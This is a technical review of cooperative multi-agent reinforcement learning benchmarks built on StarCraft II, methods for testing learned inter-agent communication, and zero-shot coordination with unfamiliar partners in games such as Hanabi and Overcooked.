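SMACv2 changes three things. First, it draws each unit's type at random at the start of every battle. Each race has two common types, each with a 45% chance of being drawn, and a special type with a 10% chance (the Colossus for Protoss, the Baneling for Zerg and the Medivac for Terran). A team of five therefore has 3⁵ = 243 possible assignments of types to agents. When the armies are the same size, the enemy gets the same mix of types.

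Second, it randomises where the units start. In some battles, the allies start at random positions on one side of the map and the enemies in mirror image on the other. In the rest, the allies start in the centre with enemies along all four diagonals.

Third, each unit type gets its real sight and attack ranges from StarCraft II instead of SMAC's uniform ones. Ellis and colleagues made one exception, a minimum attack range of 2, because melee units were otherwise too hard to use.

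SMACv2 has 15 maps, five for each race: 5 units against 5, 10 against 10, 20 against 20, 10 against 11 and 20 against 23. Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX, MAPPO, IPPO, QPLEX and a blind version of MAPPO on all of them. The blind version did not learn to play well on any map. The other methods won roughly half their battles when the armies were equal but very few when the enemy had extra units, especially at 20 against 23. Every method did worst with the Zerg. QMIX generally did best, although MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training ended. MAPPO and IPPO had nearly identical results, so MAPPO's central critic added little here too.

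These 2023 scores are a starting point for comparison and do not show the best performance the methods can reach. They come from three seeds, with a search over six combinations of settings for QMIX and nine for MAPPO. QPLEX, which did worse than QMIX on several maps, used the settings from its original paper.

To find out what made SMACv2 hard, Ellis and colleagues removed its new features one at a time on the five-unit maps and retrained MAPPO. With fixed starting positions, MAPPO won close to 100% of its battles, even though the teams were still random. Using a single unit type also made the battles easier. Restoring SMAC's uniform ranges helped only slightly. Removing the agents' memory lowered the win rate, but the agents still learned reasonable policies.

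Most of SMACv2's difficulty thus comes from the variety of fights, and less of it from hidden information. A single player commanding all five units would face the same variety. SMACv2 ensures that agents have to look at the battle, but it doesn't by itself show that they have to work out what their team-mates know.

### Only the first unit to see an enemy

The Extended Partial Observability setting of SMACv2 is meant to make coordination necessary by hiding some enemies from some units. The first unit to see an enemy can always observe it normally. When that first sighting happens, the game makes one random draw for each other unit. With probability *p*, the unit will see this enemy whenever it comes within sight range. Otherwise the enemy stays invisible to that unit, even at close range. If the first observer dies, the next unit with the enemy in range takes over its role, and the game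 draws again for the rest.

Ellis and colleagues recommend p = 0, which means only one allied unit can observe each enemy at a time. The other allies can learn about that enemy only from what the observing unit does. In this setting, six allies fight five enemies, and the mask of available actions is removed, so an order to attack an enemy out of range has no effect.

QMIX and MAPPO nearly solved several maps when all units saw normally (p = 1), but struggled to reach even modest win rates at p = 0. Results at p = 0.5 were similar to those at p = 0, so agents gained little from a 50% chance of seeing each enemy. QMIX's performance generally dropped less than MAPPO's when enemies disappeared from view.

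When Ellis and colleagues left the mask in place, win rates barely differed between p = 0 and p = 1. They think the mask lets agents heavily favour attacking, because it blocks attacks that aren't possible. The mask was meant to speed up learning, but it almost cancelled the difficulty they were trying to create. This is also a reason to distrust it in the blind-policy test.

Some of the gap between p = 1 and p = 0 would remain even if the agents signalled to each other as well as possible, because signalling through movement takes time and conveys limited information. Nobody knows the best achievable score at p = 0, so the gap is an upper limit on what better coordination could recover. Panda and colleagues also object that the game hides enemies at random, whereas in full StarCraft II units miss things that are too far away to see.

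### An enemy with a single order

SMACv2 randomises the armies but keeps SMAC's scripted opponent. SMAC's designers set this opponent to "very difficult", but Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, suspected that the setting had no effect. On three maps, they ran randomly acting agents against each difficulty level, using the same random seed every time. The enemy behaved identically at every level, and the rewards matched to at least ten decimal places. Removing the computer player from the game changed nothing either. The enemy units were following a single order stored in the map file, which sent them to a fixed point, usually where the allies start.

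*SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes how teams exploit this order. The allies hide while the enemy marches past. The enemy units get stuck at their destination with nobody to attack, and the allies kill them one at a time. Many trained teams win this way on the map where their three Stalkers and five Zealots face three Stalkers and six Zealots. Blind policies failed on that map, so a task can pass the blind test and still have a shortcut. Researchers treat this battle as one of SMAC's hardest, and some of the high win rates published for it may come from the trick.

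Michalski and colleagues found a different shortcut in their lightweight copy of SMAC. A MAPPO team left the enemy's Medivac alive until the end because it healed other enemies, which the team could then damage again for more reward. The team averaged 24.6 points, above the intended maximum of 20. Win rates are therefore safer to report than reward, but the hiding trick shows that they are still not reliable enough.

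### Opponents that vary

A small change in the opponent's behavior can greatly reduce win rates. Deng and colleagues trained QMIX and MAPPO with ten Marines against eleven. Both methods reached perfect or near-perfect win rates within 2 million steps when the enemy always shot the nearest Marine, and also when it always shot the weakest. But when the enemy chose between these two rules at random, QMIX won only 37% of battles and MAPPO 39%.

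If the enemy shoots the nearest Marine, a wounded Marine should fall back, but if it shoots the weakest, the wounded Marine should step forward and draw fire while the others attack. When the enemy may follow either rule, the team has to work out which one it faces and respond together before losing too many Marines.

Deng and colleagues' SMAC-HARD benchmark gives every SMAC map a mixture of opponent scripts, from which the game picks one at random. Language models wrote the scripts in rounds of planning, coding and criticism. Researchers can also let a learning team control the enemy. The table shows percentage win rates against the mixed opponents for teams that trained against them for 10 million steps and for teams that trained only against SMAC's original script.

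| Battle | QMIX, trained on the mixture | QMIX, trained on SMAC | MAPPO, trained on the mixture | MAPPO, trained on SMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Marines v 11 | 68 | 0 | 57 | 0 |
| 25 Marines v 25 | 78 | 0 | 46 | 0 |
| 3 Stalkers v 3 Zealots | 99 | 34 | 99 | 41 |
| 3 Stalkers v 5 Zealots | 34 | 53 | 94 | 54 |
| 2 Colossi v 64 Zerglings | 79 | 62 | 97 | 34 |
| 2 Marines v 1 Zealot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

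Deng and colleagues ran this transfer test with four methods on 23 maps. On 12 of them, none of the methods won a battle after training only on SMAC. Teams of Stalkers did better against Zealots, probably because kiting works against almost any Zealot. Against three Zealots in SMAC, a team can win by attacking aggressively, but against five it has to learn to kite, and that skill transfers to the new maps.

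The transfer results are hard to interpret without the results for teams that trained on the mixture of opponents. The fall from 78% to 0% with 25 Marines shows overfitting, because QMIX could beat the same opponents after training against them. The zeros for two Marines against one Zealot don't show overfitting, because no method beat the new Zealot even after training against it. In SMAC, the Zealot switches to attacking whichever Marine is shooting, so the Marines can take turns distracting it, but the SMAC-HARD Zealot keeps chasing one of them.

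SMAC-HARD's scores also depend on how well each method was set up. Deng and colleagues used the default settings, and in battles with three Marines on each side, QPLEX won only 4% while QMIX won 99%. A gap that large on such an easy map is more likely due to poor settings than to any difference in coordination.

*StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the script with learning teams. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022) had already trained both sides at once on two SMAC maps. Li and colleagues use ten maps and eight methods, including QMIX, VDN, QPLEX and COMA. In *paired* mode, two teams train against each other for 10 million steps. In *mixed* mode, one team trains for 2 million steps against nine opponents that do not learn: eight trained teams and the original script.

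In paired mode, win rates kept fluctuating as each side adapted to the other. DOP, a policy method with a decomposed critic, led for most of training on four of the seven maps with equal armies, and QMIX led on two. In mixed mode, DOP's average win rate reached 80%. Teams from both modes beat teams trained only against the script more often than they lost to them, which suggests that varied practice teaches more general skills.

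COMA was the weakest method, but six Marines under COMA beat five Marines under any other method almost every time. A rough calculation shows why one extra soldier matters so much. Suppose armies of size A and B shoot continuously, and each loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the size of the other: dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA. Then A² − B² stays constant. Starting from six against five, the larger army destroys the smaller one and still has √(36 − 25), or about 3.3, Marines left. When five Marines beat six in SMAC, they win because the scripted enemy wastes its advantage. Against a competent enemy, a smaller team's low win rate may be due more to its size than to poor coordination.

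In *StarCraft+*'s paired mode, a win rate depends on which methods take part, and neither MAPPO nor IPPO did. In mixed mode, the nine opponents are fixed, so a team can still overfit to them. Li and colleagues leave for future work the use of opponents that are both varied and still learning.

More recent work tests teams against opponents they did not face in training. *SLICR* (2026) adds trained enemy teams to SMAC-HARD and divides the opponents into seen and unseen ones. It also uses the game's built-in AI at three difficulty levels, and Michalski and colleagues' result is a good reason to check that those levels behave differently. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies several aspects of the enemy's behaviour in SMAX but keeps the armies and starting positions fixed, which makes failures easier to interpret.

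### Tasks that ask for more than winning a fight

Two benchmarks from 2026 address a different complaint, that SMAC tests only how well units fight. One of them, *HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has 12 maps based on the Thirty-Six Stratagems, a classical Chinese collection of cunning tactics. The maps measure almost 80 by 80 squares, compared with 32 by 32 in SMAC, and units have more abilities. A team can often win without killing every enemy, for example by destroying a key building.

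In the map based on "Besiege Wei to Rescue Zhao", 14 enemies attack the team's undefended base while the team's seven Zealots are far away. The Zealots cannot get back in time and would probably lose a direct fight. But if they approach the enemy's base, a trigger sends all the attackers home. The faster vehicles arrive before the soldiers on foot, so the Zealots can defeat the attackers one group at a time.

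Hong and colleagues tested 21 learning methods. Almost 80% of the combinations of method and map ended with a win rate of zero, and three of the maps were never won by any method. But the strongest method, dTAPE, won 97% of battles on the map with the besieged base and more than 80% on four others. Four language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, won three of 432 trials, even though a third of the prompts explained the intended solution.

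Agents could sometimes win without the intended stratagem. In one run on a map with 16 Zerglings, a method called RIIT won 93% of battles, but replays showed that it had not used the stratagem. Hong and colleagues therefore also measure behaviour. On a map where the team should open a gate once and shut it once, a human expert used special abilities twice per game, while the learning methods used them from 0 to 600 times.

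Most of HLSMAC's results come from limited training. Twelve of the methods were run with only one seed, and no run lasted more than 2 million steps. Qatten averaged 29% on one map with a standard deviation of 41 points, which is what one successful run and two complete failures would produce. The benchmark also tests strategy more directly than teamwork. Once someone has thought of marching on the enemy base, for example, seven Zealots can carry out the plan by walking to the same place.

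In Panda and colleagues' Two-Bridge, a team of five Marines can win either by reaching a beacon or by killing all the enemies. Two bridges connect the halves of the map. The nine variants combine three enemy counts (three, five or eight) with three layouts, in which the beacon is closer, the enemies are closer, or both are about equally far away. Starting positions are random within set regions.

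Panda and colleagues trained MAPPO, QMIX and MaskPPO, a version of PPO in which one controller commands all five Marines. After 10 million steps, most failures were timeouts, in which the Marines completed neither objective within five minutes. Win rates generally stayed below 60% when the objectives were equally distant. All three methods did better when the beacon was close, and MAPPO improved the most. The methods rarely won by fighting, even when their five Marines faced three opponents.

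The preference for the beacon may come partly from the rewards, since reaching it earns a final bonus of 25 and killing all the enemies earns only 10. Two-Bridge also has no fog of war, and its enemies stand still until provoked. Most importantly for a test of teamwork, one Marine can capture the beacon alone, so a team could win often even if the other four did nothing useful.

### Five checks before trusting a win rate

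The most direct way to test whether it matters that the agents are separate is to compare them with a central controller. If the controller receives everything the agents observe, it can copy any policy of theirs, so its best possible win rate is at least as high. A clear gap in its favour measures what the team loses by splitting up its information and decisions. If there is no gap, the task probably isn't testing coordination among separate agents. But this holds only if the controller has learned to play well. In Two-Bridge, both the controller and the separate agents mostly ran out of time, so their similar results are weak evidence.

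If agents win just as often when masking hides their team-mates from them, this shows only that they did not need to react to one another. They may still have coordinated by following a convention learned in training.

For all five checks, the researcher should tune the control as thoroughly as the original and use enough runs to tell a real difference from chance. The warning sign is an unchanged win rate in the first three checks and a collapse in win rate in the last two.

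| Check | What to do | Result that signals failure |
|---|---|---|
| Blind policy | Train with only the time step and the agent's number, using at least two methods. Repeat without the mask of available actions. | Any blind team wins about as often as the ordinary team. |
| Masked team-mates | Set all features of team-mates to zero and retrain, leaving everything else alone. | The win rate does not fall. |
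| One central controller | Train one policy that receives every agent's observations and chooses every action. | The separate agents do as well as a controller that wins reliably. |
| Changed starts | Test the trained team, without retraining, from new positions and with new mixes of units. | It wins far less often than a team that trained on those starts. |
| Changed opponents | Test the trained team, without retraining, against opponents left out of its training. | It wins far less often than a team that trained against those opponents. |

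## Testing whether agents communicate

Agents on a team can coordinate by sending messages, watching one another, or following habits learned in training. To tell these apart, researchers have to interfere with the messages. A higher win rate after adding a message channel is not enough to show that agents are communicating, because it can have other causes.

### Messages, visible actions and habits

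Suppose an Overseer, a flying Zerg scout, finds an enemy Roach that its team's ten Banelings cannot see. If the Overseer sends them the Roach's coordinates, it uses an *explicit channel*, a path that exists only to carry information between agents.

Agents can also communicate through actions their team-mates can see. For example, a Stalker may turn towards an enemy that its team-mate cannot see, and the team-mate may follow. SMACv2's Extended Partial Observability setting calls for this kind of communication.

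Agents can coordinate their attacks without communicating. Five Marines can all shoot the same wounded Zealot because each of them sees it, and even a team that can't see the enemy can learn to shoot enemy 2 at step 12.

Papers do not always identify a communication channel as one. OpenAI Five's pooling step passed numbers between the heroes' networks during matches. Sun and colleagues present their method as a way to make decisions easier to interpret, but during play each agent's choice depends on a summary of every agent's concepts. Both count as channels here because they can carry one agent's private observations to another.

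### How agents learn what to send

In the simplest approach, a message is one more action that an agent learns by trial and error. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) explains that this is hard because a useful message earns reward only if the receiver interprets it correctly. If the receiver doesn't, training discourages the sender from sending that message again.

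Their alternative, DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning), connects the agents' networks during training. The sender passes a real number to the receiver, and the training algorithm calculates how a slightly different number would have changed the receiver's error. The algorithm sends this *gradient* back through the channel and uses it to adjust the sender's weights. During play, the channel carries only 1 (for a positive number) or 0. Adding noise to the channel during training trains the sender to produce numbers well away from zero.

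CommNet, from Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, uses lists of real numbers during play as well. Each of the J agents receives the average of its team-mates' internal states h:

c_j = (1 / (J − 1)) Σ h_i, summed over every agent i except j.

Averaging messages can obscure an important one. If the Overseer sends 1 to report an enemy and the ten Banelings send 0, each Baneling receives 0.1 and cannot tell which unit sent the 1.

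TarMAC, from Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, lets receivers weigh messages differently. Agent i's message contains a *signature* k_i, which describes whom it is for, and a *value* v_i, which is the content. Receiver j produces a *query* q_j and computes

α_ji = softmax(q_j · k_i / √d), c_j = Σ α_ji v_i,

where d is the length of the signature. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights add up to 1. With two messages that score 3 and 0, the weights are about 0.95 and 0.05.

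Other methods limit what agents send. *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) added a gate that lets each agent decide at every step whether to send anything. In one test, agents searched a map from the original StarCraft for an enemy unit, which shared their communication channel and earned reward until they found it. The enemy learned to stay silent. Silence would help it only if the searchers would otherwise have used its messages, so this is indirect evidence that they were listening.

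*Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduces NDQ, a method that trains agents to send messages that reduce uncertainty about the receiver's best action while carrying as little information as possible. Training pushes useless messages towards zero, so the sender can drop them.

### What channels add in StarCraft

Das and colleagues tested TarMAC on traffic and navigation tasks. At a hard set of road junctions, agents using TarMAC with two rounds of messages per step succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 74% for agents without messages.

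TarMAC did much worse in StarCraft. Wang and colleagues tested it on six maps, with the units' sight range cut from 9 in SMAC to 2, and it struggled on all of them. They suspected that poor credit assignment was the cause. That may not be the full explanation, because TarMAC combined with QMIX also did far worse than NDQ, which uses QMIX's mixing network too.

Some of these maps now belong to SMAC-Comm, a set of StarCraft II battles designed to make messages important. One is the Overseer's hunt for the Roach, on a map full of cliffs. In another, three Banelings must blow up a Hydralisk together, because a Medivac will heal it if they attack one at a time. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a map where two Roaches have to go and kill four Reapers that an Overseer has found. A fourth map, with five Zealots against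 an Ultralisk, depends on positioning and timing and seems a less direct test of messages.

*LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared many channels on SMACv2. The table gives some of the win rates (%) in five-against-five battles after 3 million steps.

| Method | Terran | Protoss | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, no messages | 62 | 48 | 35 |
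| QMIX, given the full state during play | 65 | 56 | 40 |
| NDQ | 59 | 48 | 39 |
| T2MAC, which chooses when and with whom to communicate | 62 | 48 | 35 |
| TarMAC | 30 | 23 | 15 |
| Every agent sends its whole observation | 18 | 17 | 7 |

Even giving agents the full state raises QMIX's win rate by only 3 to 8 percentage points, so messages between agents can help only a little. This fits Ellis and colleagues' finding that SMACv2 is hard mainly because its fights vary so much.

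The low scores at the bottom probably reflect slower learning from many extra inputs. The implementation may also matter, because Bae and colleagues ran TarMAC with code released by Wang and colleagues, who had built a competing method. In *HiComm* (2026), QMIX earned its highest reward with full observations on all three SMACv2 maps tested. On the Protoss map, it earned 16.3 without messages, 14.1 with T2MAC and 17.4 with HiComm's own channel, which groups team-mates by unit type.

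The benefit also depends on the map. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) reports that messages helped QMIX learn sooner when three Stalkers faced five Zealots but mattered less on another map. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) uses maps where scattered units must gather before they fight, since enemies tend to cluster and kill lone units. Messages should help there, but a team might also learn to meet in the same place every time without them.

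### Signalling and listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) separates two requirements for communication. *Positive signalling* means that an agent's messages depend on what it has observed or what it does. *Positive listening* means that the messages change what the receiver does.

Lowe and colleagues showed that agents can send informative messages that other agents ignore. Two agents played one-move games with new random payoffs every round. Both saw all the payoffs, and each could send a symbol before acting. The symbols predicted the sender's next action, which looked like communication. The researchers then trained new agents that received random symbols in place of the real ones. In the smallest game, the statistical link between an agent's message and its own action was 0.20 whether agents received real or random symbols,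 and the rewards were nearly identical.

Changing a message had almost no effect on the receiver in 89% of the smallest games and in more than 99% of the largest. Messages and actions were linked because the same network layers produced both, and the link fell to 0.03 with separate networks. These agents had little need for messages, since the payoffs already helped them predict each other's moves, and their interests only partly agreed. An Overseer's team has much more reason to use messages. Still, the experiment shows that a message that looks meaningful is not evidence of communication.

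It is also easy to misjudge whether an agent uses the messages it receives. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests this by training a classifier to predict an agent's action from those messages. But the classifier can succeed even if the agent ignored them, for example because sender and receiver saw the same enemy. For this reason, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) favours Lowe and colleagues' measure of *causal influence*, which changes only the message and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes.

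Suppose a Baneling goes north with probability 0.9 after one message and 0.1 after another, and both messages are equally likely. The message then carries about 0.53 bits of information about the Baneling's action. If the probability is 0.9 after either message, it carries none. Researchers should calculate this separately for each situation, because if the same message makes healthy units advance and wounded ones retreat, averaging over all units can hide its influence.

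Lowe and colleagues accept a higher reward after adding a communication channel as sufficient evidence that agents communicate. I think it is sufficient only if nothing else has changed. A channel usually adds weights, and sometimes new training goals, which can raise the score even if no agent uses the messages.

A score can also rise when messages contain no information about what the sender saw. In the battle against Left and Right, one unit could send a random symbol that both units use to choose a target. This would cut the expected number of hits from 1.5 to 1. The symbol predicts the sender's action and affects the receiver's, but it contains no information about the enemies. A higher score alone therefore does not prove that messages depend on what the sender saw or that they change what the receiver does.

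### Four tests of a message channel

1. **Cut the channel.** Set every message to zero in the trained team. This is quick, but Lowe and colleagues warn that a network may fail simply because it has never seen such inputs.

2. **Scramble it.** Replace each message with one drawn at random from a large recorded collection. The inputs look normal individually but no longer match the sender, the moment or the battle.

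3. **Swap messages between episodes.** Replace each message with one that the same agent sent at the same time step of another battle. Use random starting positions, since a message from an identical battle would still be correct.

4. **Train an equal-sized network without messages.** Keep the architecture and the other training goals, but set the message inputs to zero from the start. Sukhbaatar and colleagues used this control in a game where five agents, drawn from a pool of 500, each had to pull a different one of five levers. CommNet's agents pulled 94% of the levers, compared with 59% for the control.

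Here is how two teams might compare. All the win rates in this table are invented.

| Condition | Team A (invented, %) | Team B (invented, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network, no messages | 50 | 50 |
| Full network with messages | 80 | 80 |
| Messages cut | 30 | 45 |
| Messages scrambled | 35 | 79 |
| Messages swapped between battles | 38 | 80 |
| Equal-sized network, trained without messages | 60 | 79 |

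The first two rows alone would suggest that each channel adds 30 points. For Team A, the larger network accounts for 10 of those points and messages for the other 20. Team A loses 42 points when its messages are swapped, more than the 20 it gained from them, because false directions send its Banelings to the wrong place, whereas the control team learned to search without directions.

Team B's messages contribute almost nothing to its performance. Its win rate falls to 45% when zeros replace the messages, but only because the agents are not used to receiving zeros. If scrambling the messages had hurt Team B and swapping them had not, the agents might have been using messages to keep track of time, since swapped messages still come from the right time step.

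These four tests measure whether messages matter to the receivers. To test signalling, researchers can train a classifier to predict from a message something only the sender saw, such as the Roach's direction. It should do better on new battles than a classifier given only the time step and the sender's identity.

Wang and colleagues ran the first test on NDQ. Dropping 80% of its messages barely affected its win rates, but dropping all of them caused a steep fall. NDQ's training pushes useless messages towards zero, so the zeros that replace dropped messages are less unusual inputs for it than for most networks. The fall is therefore fairly good evidence that the agents use the messages they receive. The test does not show how well an equal-sized team would have done if trained without messages.

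### A protocol written by a language model

In May 2026, Bae and colleagues introduced LMAC, in which a language model designs the messages before training. They give GPT-4.1 a description of the task and of each number in the state and the observations, and it writes a Python function that turns observations into messages. A separate network then tries to reconstruct the full state from one agent's history, with and without the messages. The language model uses the results to revise its function twice, first to supply missing information and then to reduce differences in the information the agents have. QMIX trains the team with the finished function, and the language model is not used during the battles.

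For the Roach hunt, the first version sent the Roach's position relative to the Overseer, which doesn't help a Baneling that doesn't know where the Overseer is. The first revision added clues to the Overseer's position, and the second added a fixed reference point and the identities of the units each agent could see. Across SMAC-Comm, the average win rates for the three versions were 69%, 78% and 83%.

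Bae and colleagues tested LMAC on four SMAC-Comm maps, including a new one with 20 Banelings, as well as on SMACv2, Google Research Football and a foraging game. They compared it with plain QMIX and eight communication methods. On the SMAC-Comm maps, LMAC learned fastest and nearly matched QMIX given the full state. It won 96% of battles in the Roach hunt, compared with 56% for SMS, which selects messages by their estimated usefulness, and 23% for TarMAC. Against the Hydralisk, LMAC won 75%, SMS 22% and TarMAC 12%.

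The most informative experiment put TarMAC's messages into LMAC's training system. The agents won only 25% and 17% of games on these two maps, so LMAC's extra training goals alone cannot explain its advantage. This is strong evidence that the messages' content mattered.

On SMACv2, LMAC won 68% of battles with Terran, 58% with Protoss and 42% with Zerg, 6 to 10 percentage points more than plain QMIX. It also beat QMIX given the full state by 2 to 3 points. Messages cannot contain more information than the full state, so that margin must come from chance or from how LMAC learns. The comparison somewhat favoured LMAC, because Bae and colleagues reported it with its best-performing threshold for judging reconstructions but ran the other methods with their default settings.

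The language model costs only about $0.23 per training run, but the rest of the method makes training slower. Training on the Hydralisk map took 7 hours 56 minutes, compared with 4 hours 12 minutes for QMIX.

### How much people can read

Researchers have interpreted learned messages mainly in simple tasks. In a traffic game, most of CommNet's messages were close to zero, but cars sent some groups of similar messages from particular locations, and the other car tended to brake in response. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, two agents had to reach a goal at the same moment. The first to get next to it kept sending a single number, 5.24, until the other signalled that it was ready too. Wang and colleagues report that one or two such numbers are enough even in complex StarCraft tasks, but a short message can still be hard to interpret. TarMAC's weights show which messages an agent attends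 to, but not what they mean.

LMAC's messages are much easier to read because they come from commented code, which anyone who knows Python can check. In the first version for the Roach hunt, the Overseer sends 14 numbers. Two give the Roach's relative position, one shows whether it is visible, and the other 11 identify the Overseer and never change.

However, the code does not show how a Baneling uses the message, because the Baneling's network combines the message with its own history into 20 unlabeled numbers. Sending the Baneling the Roach's position from another battle would show whether it goes to the wrong place.

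## Pairing agents with partners they did not train with

Agents that train together can coordinate through habits that agents outside the team don't share. Ordinary tests in SMAC and Dota 2 don't disrupt these habits, because the agents that play together also trained together. Researchers find out how much a team relies on them by replacing some of its members with agents that trained separately.

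### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small game. Two players who cannot talk each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they score 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they score nothing.

In self-play, a pair soon settles on one of the nine better levers. These nine are interchangeable, so a pair that trains separately is equally likely to settle on any of them. When players from two such pairs meet, they choose the same lever one time in nine and score 0.11 on average.

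A newcomer should pull the 0.9 lever because it is the only one with that payoff, and two strangers have no way to coordinate on one of the nine interchangeable levers. If both reason this way, they score 0.9 every time.

Whether the 0.9 lever is the best choice depends on the partner, since it earns nothing with a player who learned to pull lever 7. Suppose the partner pulls the 0.9 lever with probability q and otherwise pulls one of the other nine at random. The newcomer's expected reward is 0.9q from the 0.9 lever and (1 − q)/9 from any other, so the 0.9 lever is better if q is above about 11%.

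*Zero-shot coordination* means that agents work well together the first time they meet, without having trained together. Hu and colleagues imagine designers who separately build agents for games they do not yet know, and ask which learning method the designers should all agree to use. The designers may agree on a method, but not on a convention such as "choose lever 7".

### How to build a cross-play table

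*Cross-play* tests how well agents from separate training runs cooperate. For a two-player game, a researcher trains agents with the same method several times, using a different random seed for each run. The agent from run i then plays many games in the first seat with the agent from run j in the second, and their average score goes in row i, column j of a table. If the seats have different jobs, each pair also has to play with the seats swapped.

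Suppose four runs of the lever game settle on levers 3, 7, 7 and 9:

| | Run A (lever 3) | Run B (lever 7) | Run C (lever 7) | Run D (lever 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run A** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Run B** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Run C** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Run D** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, which average 1. The other twelve cells are cross-play scores and average 2/12, or about 0.17. Each run fills a whole row and column, so these cells are not independent measurements. A researcher who treats them as independent will be too confident in the average.

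Agents that fail with partners trained separately by the same method are unlikely to do well with people or with agents of a different kind. Success with such partners is much weaker evidence that they will, because agents that differ only in their random seed are about as similar as separately trained partners can be.

### Stubborn cooks

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a test from the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and serve it for 20 points. Both can see the whole kitchen. The test has five layouts, including Coordination Ring, where the cooks must circle in the same direction to avoid blocking each other.

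Carroll and colleagues argue that self-play prepares agents for opponents much better than for partners. In a purely competitive game, a person's mistake can only help an agent that has prepared for the best possible opponent. When the players share a reward, the same mistake hurts them both. In their example, an agent expects its partner to play correctly and chooses a plan that would then earn 8 points, but the pair gets only 1 point when the partner makes a mistake.

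To address this, they recorded 12 to 17 games between people on each layout and trained a network on half of the recordings to imitate the players by predicting their moves. They used PPO to train an agent with this network as its partner. A second network, trained on the other half, served as a test partner. Self-play agents scored very well with themselves but far worse with the test partner, and agents trained with an imitation did much better with it.

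The pattern was weaker with 60 real people. The agents trained with an imitation beat the self-play agents on three layouts and did about as well on the other two. Carroll and colleagues had excluded games in which people mostly stood around or got in the agent's way. When they included those games, the overall advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents kept trying to move in one direction and bumped into people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots and waited for their human partner to collect the soup from it, while the partner was busy filling the other.

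### Shuffling the colours in Hanabi

In Hanabi, players build one stack of cards per colour, in order from 1 to 5. They cannot see their own cards, so they use a limited number of hints to tell each other which cards have a certain colour or number. The five colours are interchangeable, like the nine levers. A self-play pair may learn that a red hint means "play your newest card", which a new partner has no way to know.

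Hu and colleagues' method, *Other-Play*, makes such conventions useless during training. It looks for the policy π that maximises

E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ],

where J is the expected score, π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the colours, so one player's red may be the other's blue. A special meaning for red hints then fails in most games. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers. Any of them earns 1/9 on average, so training settles on the 0.9 lever.

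Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD, a strong self-play method for Hanabi, and to a version of SAD that also learns to predict whether a card is playable. They trained 12 agents per method, using four network designs with three seeds each.

| Method | Self-play score (maximum 25) | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
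| SAD with card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are within 0.2 points of each other, so anyone who looked only at them would think the four methods equally good.

Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so its high cross-play score was a poor guide to how well it would play with people.

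Other-Play requires the designer to know the game's symmetries in advance, and it blocks only conventions that depend on them. For example, one Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that still works when the colours are shuffled.

### Practising with many partners

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play, a training method that needs neither symmetries nor recordings of people. It first trains 32 agents separately in self-play and saves each at three points: before training, when it earns half its final reward, and at the end. A new agent then trains with these 96 partners, which no longer learn, so it has to adapt to them. The partners vary in their conventions because they were trained from different random seeds, and they vary in skill because they include early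 versions.

The clumsy partners were essential. The table shows the average number of soups served per game in Strouse and colleagues' version of Overcooked.

| New partner | Trained with all 96 partners | Trained with the 32 finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a person | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The score with the imitation was 8.4 when there were four original agents instead of 32, and 10.8 when there were 128. In a study with 114 people, Fictitious Co-Play agents served more soups than self-play agents or agents trained with an imitation of a person. People stood still for much of each game, which self-play agents rarely see in training but agents that train with untrained partners see often.

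However, all 32 original agents pursue the same reward, and people may have other goals. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who wants to cook only tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent ignores this preference and adds onions, which makes the soup worthless.

### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar kitchens?

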